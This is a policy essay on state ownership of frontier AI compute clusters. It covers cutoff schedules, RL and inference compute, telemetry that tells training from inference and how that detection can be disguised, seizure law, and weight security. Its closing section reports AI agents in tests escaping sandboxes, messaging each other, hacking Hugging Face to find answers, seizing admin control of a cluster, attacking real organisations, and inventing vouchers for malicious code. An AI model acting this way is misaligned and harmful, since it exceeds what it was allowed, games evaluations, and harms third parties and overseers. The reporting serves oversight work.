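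The table starts with a cutoff of 800,000 H100-equivalents and lowers it just fast enough to keep the same capabilities out of private clusters. Under an ownership law, each reduction would require the state to acquire more facilities.

| Years after the law takes effect | Cutoff at threefold gains (H100-equivalents) | Cutoff at sixfold gains (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
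| 1 | 267,000 | 133,000 |
| 2 | 89,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 3,700 |

At first the state would own only the three largest sites. After two years of sixfold annual algorithmic gains, it would also be taking clusters smaller than Jupiter, the German research supercomputer. After three years, it would have to find and compensate the owners of clusters as small as 3,700 H100-equivalents. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a cluster that size would draw about 3 megawatts, far below the 25-megawatt threshold at which Senator Warner's bill would require a data center to disclose its electricity use.

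Companies would also plan around the schedule. A firm considering a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could work out that it would lose the machines within two years. Chips become outdated quickly, so the firm might accept this if the compensation were good. Otherwise it would build abroad or build a cluster small enough to keep for longer.

A licensing agency could lower its cutoff much more easily, because the owners would keep their machines. The government could own the few largest clusters, set by a high or relative cutoff, and require licences for smaller clusters above a second cutoff that falls with g. But licences would then be the main way of containing dangerous capabilities, and the government would have to justify owning the largest clusters by the lead they give it.

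## Reinforcement learning and inference as uses of the same machines

"Training facility" is no longer a clear category, although the ownership proposals assume it is. The category was roughly accurate when pre-training took most of the computation, because pre-training kept one tightly connected cluster busy for weeks. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, consists largely of running the model. Developers also run finished models for longer to get better answers. One site can do pre-training, reinforcement learning and this longer inference in the same day.

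### The steps of a reinforcement learning run

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at programming. The run repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a batch of problems and writes several attempts at each.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts, for example by running the code against tests.
3. The training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
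4. The machines that write the attempts load the new weights and start on the next batch.

*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that a typical batch for a model with 32 billion parameters has about 8,000 attempts, and that scoring them takes a negligible part of the time. Pre-training uses a fixed stock of text, but in reinforcement learning the developer has to keep generating new data. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every update changes the model, so the old attempts no longer show how it behaves.

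Generating the attempts is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck, since the update can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. Generation took 65 percent of training time on average in tests of a small model in *SRT* (2026). *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70 percent for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which trained two Cantonese models, generation took 81 percent of each step for one and 87 percent for the other. In an earlier, much cheaper stage it took only 37 and 23 percent, so the share depends heavily on the task and the length of the attempts.

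Generation accounts for a smaller share of the operations (FLOP) than of the time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation is a quarter of the FLOP, even when it takes four fifths of the time. Whether a developer exceeds a cutoff in FLOP therefore depends mostly on the updates, while generation matters more for a cutoff in chips.

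Generation also needs little networking between groups of chips. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used a small group of machines for the updates, a larger group for generation, and a separate cluster for scoring. In 16-bit format, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model come to 512 gigabits. *SortedRL* reports that generating one batch with a model of that size usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second could deliver the new weights in under a minute and send back 8,000 attempts of 16,000 tokens each in about half a second. The chips within each group still need fast links if the model is too big for one chip, but the groups could be in different states.

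If a training run uses a million H100-equivalents and four fifths of them generate attempts, only 200,000 need to be in the cluster that updates the weights. The other 800,000 could sit in several commercial inference sites, connected by links far too slow to meet the 100-gigabit test in Executive Order 14110. A rule that adds up all the chips one developer uses would still cover them.

### Shares of computing by use

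No leading developer publishes a full breakdown of its computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on the final training runs of released models:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
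| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write), and models the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

OpenAI also used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 to serve customers. If final training runs were still a tenth of its computing for research and training, they used only about a twentieth of its total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60 and 40 percent.

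Figures that separate pre-training from reinforcement learning are rarer. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model as having had about as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. In the Cantonese project, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours and the other stages took 327 in total. But that project started from existing models, so somebody else had already done most of the pre-training.

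These figures weaken the case for taking a developer's whole fleet to control its largest training runs, because most of the fleet is used for other work most of the time.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A developer can also make a finished model more capable without changing its weights. The model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers put most of their additional computing into this. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, cites research in which ten times as much inference on a task often helped as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. He turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in factors of ten:

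**effective scale = factors of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × factors of ten in extra inference**

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27, yet it would stay below the American threshold of 10^26. Ord thinks this could make regulating by training compute unworkable.

Ord acknowledges that the rule of thumb has limits. Extra inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. With many methods, more computing eventually adds nothing, although OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

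The total compute needed depends on how many people want such answers. A model with a trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. An answer that takes ten thousand times as much compute needs 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 14 hours on one H100 at 40 percent utilization, which is a generous assumption for generation. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could produce about 1,700 of these answers a day, and a million a day would take nearly 580,000 H100s. Owning the largest clusters would therefore let a state limit how widely people use this method, but it would do little to stop a small group that has the weights of a good model and a few important questions.

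Ord also expects inference to reduce the need for huge single sites, since developers can spread inference over many locations much more easily than pre-training. Governments would then learn less from watching the largest data centers.

He was writing in early 2025, after reports that pre-training much beyond the scale of GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. Epoch AI still estimates that the computation used in large training runs is growing about fivefold a year. But by xAI's account, roughly half the training of Grok 4, the largest known run, was reinforcement learning, so growth in total training computation is weaker evidence about pre-training than it looks.

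OpenAI's models have recently been improving faster at predicting text, which is better evidence that pre-training still matters because OpenAI measured this before post-training. But GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, so a state that controlled only pre-training would miss gains as large as the one between them.

### Models that produce training data

Developers can also use inference to produce training data. They can have a model work on problems for a long time, check its solutions, and add the good ones to the next model's training data. The next model then learns to produce such solutions without the long search.

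Ord illustrates how far this can go with AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. It started with random play. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through many possible moves before each turn, and then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search better. After 40 days of training, its rating with search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional.

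It is uncertain whether language models can improve as much by the same method. Most writing has no clear measure of success like winning a game of Go, and Ord lists several ways the process could stall. But even a modest version of the process matters for an ownership law. A private inference site could spend months producing synthetic text, and its owner could then carry the data to a smaller cluster for training. Ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

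### How existing laws count post-training

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The law doesn't specify whether the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning count, though reinforcement learning requires them. The March 2026 amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's text, so the RAISE Act probably counts post-training the same way.

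The EU's AI Act is broader. Its recitals, which guide the interpretation of the law, include compute from all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 3 × 10^25 to generate the data, its total is 1.2 × 10^26 by the European method but may be only 9 × 10^25 in California. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore do a good deal of reinforcement learning on an open model without taking on those duties.

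None of these laws counts the computing a model uses to answer customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to look at, but that regulators need separate rules for inference. Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers making cloud companies report when a customer uses more than a set amount of computing to run a model. This would be more intrusive than a training threshold, because the cloud company would have to learn what the customer was doing. Such a rule would also be of little help to a law about owning machines, since heavy use of a model may last an afternoon and move to another site the next day.

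### Ownership by use or by capacity

An ownership law could apply only to clusters that their owners use for large training runs, which would keep its scope small and leave commercial inference alone. But a site built to serve customers can start training without any visible change. Clusters' uses and users already change. For example, Epoch AI reports that SpaceX has changed its business model to rent some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google.

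Switching faces some practical obstacles. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company serves a developer's model to its own customers, the developer may not control those chips and so can't move them to research. But that limit is contractual, and the companies can change it. At a site the size of Colossus 2, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a day, so a law based on use needs continuous monitoring, because even weekly inspections would be too rare.

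A law based on capacity avoids this, because it applies whatever the machines are doing. But it would reach much further into the private market. If the state took the sites that OpenAI uses, about half of what it acquired would be the equipment behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products. The government would have to keep those services running or cut off their customers. A lower capacity threshold would also catch companies with no frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

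Capacity is also getting harder to express in one number. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. *SortedRL* explains that memory speed limits generation more than arithmetic does. Since H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, a fixed cutoff in those units allows more generation every year, and therefore more reinforcement learning.

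A compromise would exempt large inference sites whose owners physically limit what the machines can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one way to do this. The operator divides the site into pods of perhaps 128 chips, slightly fewer than the 144 in two of Microsoft's racks at Fairwater. Links are fast inside each pod and slow between pods, so a pod can run a model for customers, but the pods can't exchange gradients quickly enough for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without needing to see any code.

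A strict enough bandwidth limit would slow reinforcement learning too. At 100 megabits a second, loading a trillion-parameter model in 8-bit format takes about 22 hours, so a pod could not get new weights every few minutes. Text for customers would fit easily, since even 100,000 tokens a second take only about 3 megabits a second, but images and video might not. The institute acknowledges this drawback and warns that the limits may fail if training methods change. Low-communication training is one such change, and a developer could also update only a small part of the model, which takes much less data.

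### Telling training from inference

The most useful physical difference between training and inference is the weight update. Both pass data forward through the model, but only training then works backward to calculate how the weights should change, and changes them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token.

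Rahman and Tajdari used once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across nine types of chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It detected between 43 and 87 percent of training in the hardest cases of deliberate disguise. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training work. An owner who controls the software could falsify the readings, so the method depends on tamper-resistant chips.

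An inspector's own sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They used its readings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on previously unseen models, mainly because the weight update has a distinctive electrical pattern. Disguising the workload made detection harder but reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

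Both methods need examples of training to learn from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method in which the inspector instead records the chip doing its permitted work and later looks for anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If the original recording is bad, though, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it has. Kimpson tested one chip running a very small model. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips together, but nobody has yet tried this at the scale of a real site.

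Metering the whole building would be far simpler. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate and then exchange data about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The most effective disguise hid 13 percent of runs for a full day but nearly doubled the computation needed for training. This is encouraging for a frontier-only rule, because doubling the cost of a frontier run is a serious deterrent. However, the power data came from a simulation, and some kinds of inference have the same rhythm that the meter detects.

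Reinforcement learning is the hardest case. Rahman and Tajdari do not list it among training workloads, and a chip that only generates attempts never updates weights, so even a perfect classifier would correctly label it as inference. Inspectors would have to look for other signs, such as a cluster that loads new weights every few minutes, whereas a commercial service might keep the same ones for weeks. They could also use power readings, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) does, to calculate the maximum amount of hidden computing that could have taken place, whatever its type.

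Otherwise inspectors need records of what the machines did. The institute's report on verification describes repeating a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. This requires access to the developer's code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses secure hardware that could prove particular facts about a job without revealing the code or data. Even complete records of a site's work would not show how the text is used afterwards. A developer can save its customers' programming sessions, score them by whether the code worked, and train on them at another site a month later.

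## How a government would acquire, pay for and run the clusters

To own the largest AI clusters, the US government would have to take them from companies or build its own, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited its plants. Either way, it would need legal authority, a great deal of money, and an organization able to run the machines.

### Legal authority

The president can't seize the clusters without authority from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, now more influential than the main one, said that a president's power is weakest when he acts against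 the will of Congress.

A president would have a weaker case today than Truman had. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Biden administration later used for its reporting rule, originally let the president requisition materials, property and facilities under Title II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Truman didn't use Title II, and his lawyers called its seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let Title II lapse in 1953 (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023), and a court could easily read that as Congress withholding the power.

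One seizure law from the period is still in force. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But it covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits physical goods such as ammunition much better than training runs.

The remaining provisions of the Defense Production Act could let the government use a cluster but not own it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I. The first, which agencies use routinely, lets the government give its orders priority through a DX rating. An order for computing time at New Carlisle would be fairly ordinary, and the act would protect Amazon if Anthropic sued for breach of contract.

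The second power lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. Read literally, this wording could cover a whole cluster. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a government project could claim enough computing power to prevent anyone else from doing a frontier run. She adds that lawyers dispute this, especially if Congress and the courts haven't approved it. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, and the Supreme Court has become skeptical of sweeping powers based on vague wording.

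Title III lets the government buy equipment and install it in private factories, so in principle the state could own racks of chips inside Amazon's building if it bought them first.

The act is also temporary. Most of it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a House bill that would extend it by five years. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that money from the act was still going to a gas pipeline in October. Agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress has often renewed the act late and backdated the renewal, but a permanent state monopoly would need a firmer legal basis.

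Acquiring the clusters would require a new statute, probably one that uses eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so owners would mostly argue about the price. Under a 1931 law, the government can take land quickly by filing a declaration and depositing its estimate of the price with a court. Title passes at once, and the parties argue about the final amount afterwards. But chips, which make up most of a cluster's value, are movable property, so Congress would have to write a similar procedure for them.

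### Just compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this protection covers movable goods as well as land. Compensation is usually the property's market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking.

Land and buildings are easy to value from comparable sales, but access to power is harder. A site with a working grid connection is worth much more than an empty field because new connections take a long time to get, and the market price would include that advantage.

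The owner normally can't recover lost profits or the cost of disruption, but the Supreme Court made an exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The army had taken over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Court held that the owner could also claim for the customers it lost, partly because it couldn't set up elsewhere temporarily. The Court said the value of a business also counts when the government takes it over to keep running it. If the state kept renting Amazon's machines to Amazon's customers, Amazon would have a good argument for more than the price of the hardware.

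A government that takes a cluster might owe the tenant nothing. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output of plate for the year, including steel that the Omnia company had contracted to buy below the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, which it had only made impossible to perform, so it owed Omnia nothing. Someone who leases property, by contrast, can claim compensation for the rest of the lease. Anthropic's claim at New Carlisle would therefore depend on whether its agreement with Amazon is a lease of particular machines or a contract for a service. Most cloud agreements look more like service contracts.

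### The price of one site

New Carlisle cost about $35 billion at 1.1 gigawatts, by the May 2026 estimate. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume that hardware is 80 percent of the total cost and loses its value evenly over four years. On those assumptions, the government would owe roughly these amounts, in billions of dollars:

| Age of the hardware | Computing equipment | Land, building and power | Total |
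|---|---|---|---|
| New | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| 1 year | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| 2 years | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| 3 years | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The state would pay $7 billion less for each year it waited to buy, but after three years the cluster would probably no longer be at the frontier.

Amazon would argue for a valuation based on income. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, and with every chip rented out, the site would earn:

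**818,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours = $14.3 billion a year**

If rents fell by a quarter each year, a one-year-old site would earn about $33 billion over its three remaining years, before running costs. The table lists the same equipment at $21 billion. Its value is probably between these figures, because Amazon's chips may rent for less than Nvidia's at the same rated speed and a buyer would discount future income. The parties could reasonably disagree by several billion dollars over the price of one building.

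Scaling the $35 billion by power gives about $150 billion for the five largest sites when new. That is probably too low, because Amazon designs its own chips and most of the other sites use Nvidia's more expensive ones. For comparison, Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, which would be about $122 billion today. The government could afford this purchase once, but it would have to keep buying if the cutoff fell as algorithms improved.

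### Taking clusters or building new ones

Taking over existing clusters is quicker than building new ones. The state would get working machines, trained technicians and a power supply on the first day. It would also take on customers who depend on the machines, and buildings with the security weaknesses that led the Harris brothers to recommend a new site.

A cluster can be built quickly. Berg and Ho note that xAI built the original Colossus in just over four months, when even 16 months is usually considered impressive. Supplying electricity can take longer, since power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. A priority order would get the state its chips sooner but delay deliveries to other buyers.

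If the government built its own clusters, companies would still have theirs, so a state monopoly would also require a law banning private clusters above the cutoff. Compensation for the ban is a separate legal question from compensation for a seizure. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of rule it is. A company could obey the ban by selling some of its chips or dividing a cluster into smaller ones. It would then keep much of its investment, and the government might owe it little or nothing.

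This seems the cheapest way to get a frontier-only monopoly. The state would buy only the chips it wanted to use and give owners a few years to comply. The companies would sue, and those that had just spent $35 billion on a site would have a stronger case than those still planning one.

### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. They assumed ample money and political support, and were not recommending or predicting such a project.

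Berg and Ho reached the figure in two ways. They first took a budget equal to the Apollo program's peak share of GDP, about $244 billion a year for three years. They assumed that 80 percent goes to hardware, that chips give 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, and that the run lasts 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, which gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. They then added up the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway, about 27 million H100-equivalents, and assumed that most of them would go to one project. They got about 3 × 10^29 FLOP from this, though the training-time formula gives closer to 1.8 × 10^29.

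The electricity estimate is the weakest part. It put the chips' demand at 7.4 gigawatts, which new gas plants already planned for 2027 seemed able to supply. But it multiplied the chips' power by their 40 percent utilization, and chips also draw power while waiting for data. Without that step, the figure is 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the 8.8 gigawatts of planned gas capacity. One enormous site by the end of 2027 therefore looks much less realistic than the estimate suggested, although the project could spread the chips over several linked sites.

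Private spending has since overtaken their budget. The largest technology companies will spend $670 billion on clusters in 2026, over two and a half times the Apollo figure, but that money is split among rivals. If a government combined the five largest sites today, they could do about 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a sixth of the estimate, with a year left to reach it. Most of Anthropic's models in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the need for a run this large is less obvious than it was in 2025.

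Berg and Ho also pointed out that developers have to do smaller test runs before a very large one, and that these take time however many chips are available. Their project would consolidate most of the country's AI chips, whereas a government that took only the frontier clusters would have far fewer.

### Government-owned, contractor-operated sites

Few people expect civil servants to run a frontier cluster, and the 1946 Act did not require them to run nuclear plants. Section 4(c)(2) required the Commission to produce fissionable material in its own facilities but allowed it to hire contractors to do the work. The contracts had to limit subcontracting and require reports, frequent inspections and compliance with the Commission's safety and security rules. The president set the quantity to produce each year.

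At sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories, the government owns the site and the equipment, and a company, university or partnership employs the staff. The department reimburses the contractor's costs and pays it a fee. Union Carbide once ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge on the same terms, and General Electric ran the reactors at Hanford.

For AI, it would help to separate the operator from the users. The operator would keep the chips running and guard the building, while developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would send researchers to train their own models. The operator shouldn't be one of the developers, or a company that owns a large share of one, since it could slow a rival's run or learn what the rival was doing. UT-Battelle, for example, has no competing frontier model.

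The laboratories already generally let outside companies use many of their facilities for free if they publish their results, and charge the full cost if they want to keep the results secret. Under the second rule, a developer would pay for its run and keep the trained weights. If weights were instead treated as the 1946 Act treated plutonium, the state would own them. The contract would have to specify who owns the weights, because it is unclear whether patent or copyright law protects them.

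The government would also have to replace aging chips. Keeping the average age of the chips at New Carlisle constant would cost $7 billion a year on the assumptions above, and the five largest sites together would need about $30 billion. The Energy Department's annual budget is roughly $50 billion. Congress could cover this by charging developers rent, and $2 an hour would bring in more than enough. If it relied on yearly appropriations instead, the clusters under the state's monopoly could fall behind the frontier.

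The main problems in sharing a site are scheduling and secrecy. Two developers can use separate halls with separate networks, but then neither can use the whole cluster for its largest run. If they take turns, someone has to decide who goes first. Developers now settle that by buying more machines. Under a state monopoly, an official or a contractor would decide, and a developer that had to wait a few months could lose its lead.

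Lockwood, who has worked on both government and industry supercomputers, doubts that plans for public AI take running costs and staffing seriously enough. He argues that the best researchers would have to earn more than the president, and that many would still dislike working by consensus with colleagues nobody can fire. He asks what happens to the GPUs when Congress fails to pass a budget. He also considers government supercomputers much less reliable than commercial ones, and would like to see a laboratory machine fully train a trillion-parameter model rather than run only a few training steps for a paper.

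The laboratories' record, which Lockwood himself defends, answers some of this. He worked in government computing as a contractor's employee, and the contractor kept paying him when Congress failed to pass a budget. Contractors can also pay above civil service rates. Federal law caps how much of a contractor employee's salary the government will reimburse, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. The problem mostly disappears if developers employ the researchers.

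His point about reliability is harder to answer. The laboratories have mainly run many separate jobs for scientists, and their success is weak evidence that they could keep a million chips working on one model for weeks. A state that took over a frontier cluster would probably do best to keep the existing technicians, as the Commission kept its wartime contractors.

### Pressure without ownership

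The Department of War put Anthropic under severe pressure in early 2026 without owning any part of the company or its clusters. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The military had been using Claude under a policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

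On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential. He thought the government had a reasonable argument for demanding the existing model on new contract terms, but a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain it. He also quoted the former judge James Baker's remark that just having such a power available can be enough leverage.

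Anthropic refused, and Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the act. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do "any commercial activity" with the company.

Taken literally, that order could have cut Anthropic off from its computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent machines to Anthropic and have military contracts, so they would have had to choose between the two customers. The government would have shut Anthropic out of New Carlisle without taking any chips. In court, the government retreated from this reading. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports the government's assurance that contractors could still use Claude for other work.

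The courts have disagreed about the rest. On August 27 the district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second procurement law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld that designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), from a technology industry association, explains that the majority considered Anthropic's conduct and not its motives. An American company can therefore count as a supply chain risk because it openly enforces limits in its contract. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) reports that the vote was 2–1 and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

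The government has also put pressure on Anthropic over releases, temporarily restricting access to its Fable 5 model, according to The Cairo Review. It reportedly did so after Amazon's cloud division warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. This suggests that a cloud company that owns the machines can give the state useful information.

Owning a cluster would not have settled the military dispute, because Claude was already running on the department's systems and the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not alter Claude there, shut it down or see how the department used it.

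## What control of the cluster gives a government, and what it leaves outside

People who want the state to own frontier clusters usually want it to keep spies from stealing models, contain dangerous models during training and testing, be able to stop a training run, or keep a few companies from becoming too powerful. Owning the building gives a government control of the chips, physical access and network connections, but not of the algorithms, the researchers' knowledge, or copies of a model that have already left the building.

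### Protecting model weights from theft

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte in 8-bit format, which a thief with unrestricted access could send over a 10-gigabit connection in 13 minutes.

RAND's five security levels describe how strong an attacker a site can keep out. The lowest stops hobbyists, and the highest is meant to stop the best spy agencies, which can have more than a thousand people working on such attacks. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how those people might break into the network, recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, and learn about a model from the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

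State control of the building helps more with protecting model weights from theft than with the other aims. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect weights from a determined state without government help. A site built like the secure rooms where American agencies handle classified information would have thick walls, armed guards, no outside network and no phones. The government also has experience guarding against disloyal insiders. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk actions.

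But a licence could require most of these measures at a private site such as New Carlisle, and companies can do much themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Limiting bandwidth also slows theft. A thief would need a month to send a terabyte over a link of 3 megabits a second, which is enough to serve text to customers. Ownership would let the state impose all of this at once, without negotiating each measure or defending it in court.

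Staff are harder to secure than buildings. By one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, so strict background checks could exclude many of the people the site needs. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules need only cover the small groups who work directly on frontier models, since most research doesn't require reading the full weights. But a researcher without access to the weights may still know how to train the model, and security searches can't detect that knowledge.

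The protection also weakens once a model goes on sale. Nevo said there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract its weights. If a company trains a model at a state site and then serves it from twenty private ones, a thief can target the least secure. Owning the training cluster protects the weights mainly before release, unless the state also restricts where the model runs.

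### Containing dangerous models

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) repeatedly took unauthorized actions on the internet during tests. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) counted at least four disclosures of such incidents in a month. These incidents are a good case for evaluating the air-gapped sites that Hammond and Hogarth proposed.

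OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious incident. OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software, and that service could go online. In May, during reinforcement learning runs, agents found ways to reach the internet through the service and to leave each other messages on it. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. They later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

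OpenAI's security team discovered the extent of this on July 19, almost eight weeks after an agent first got online. Another team had seen some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an earlier outage didn't know how significant it was.

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside firm, Irregular, ran test environments that were supposed to be offline, but a misunderstanding left them connected to the internet. Claude, which had been told it had no internet access, attacked real organizations while treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organizations it had reached by then had noticed nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports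 that a larger search brought the total to four, all in tests that Irregular had built.

The third operator was a government. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which the institute gave agents internet access to measure what they could do with a human attacker's resources. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. One agent invented people to vouch for malicious code it was trying to add to public software, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI noticed after about three days and contained the incident within roughly an hour.

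| Operator | How agents reached the internet | Would an air gap have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
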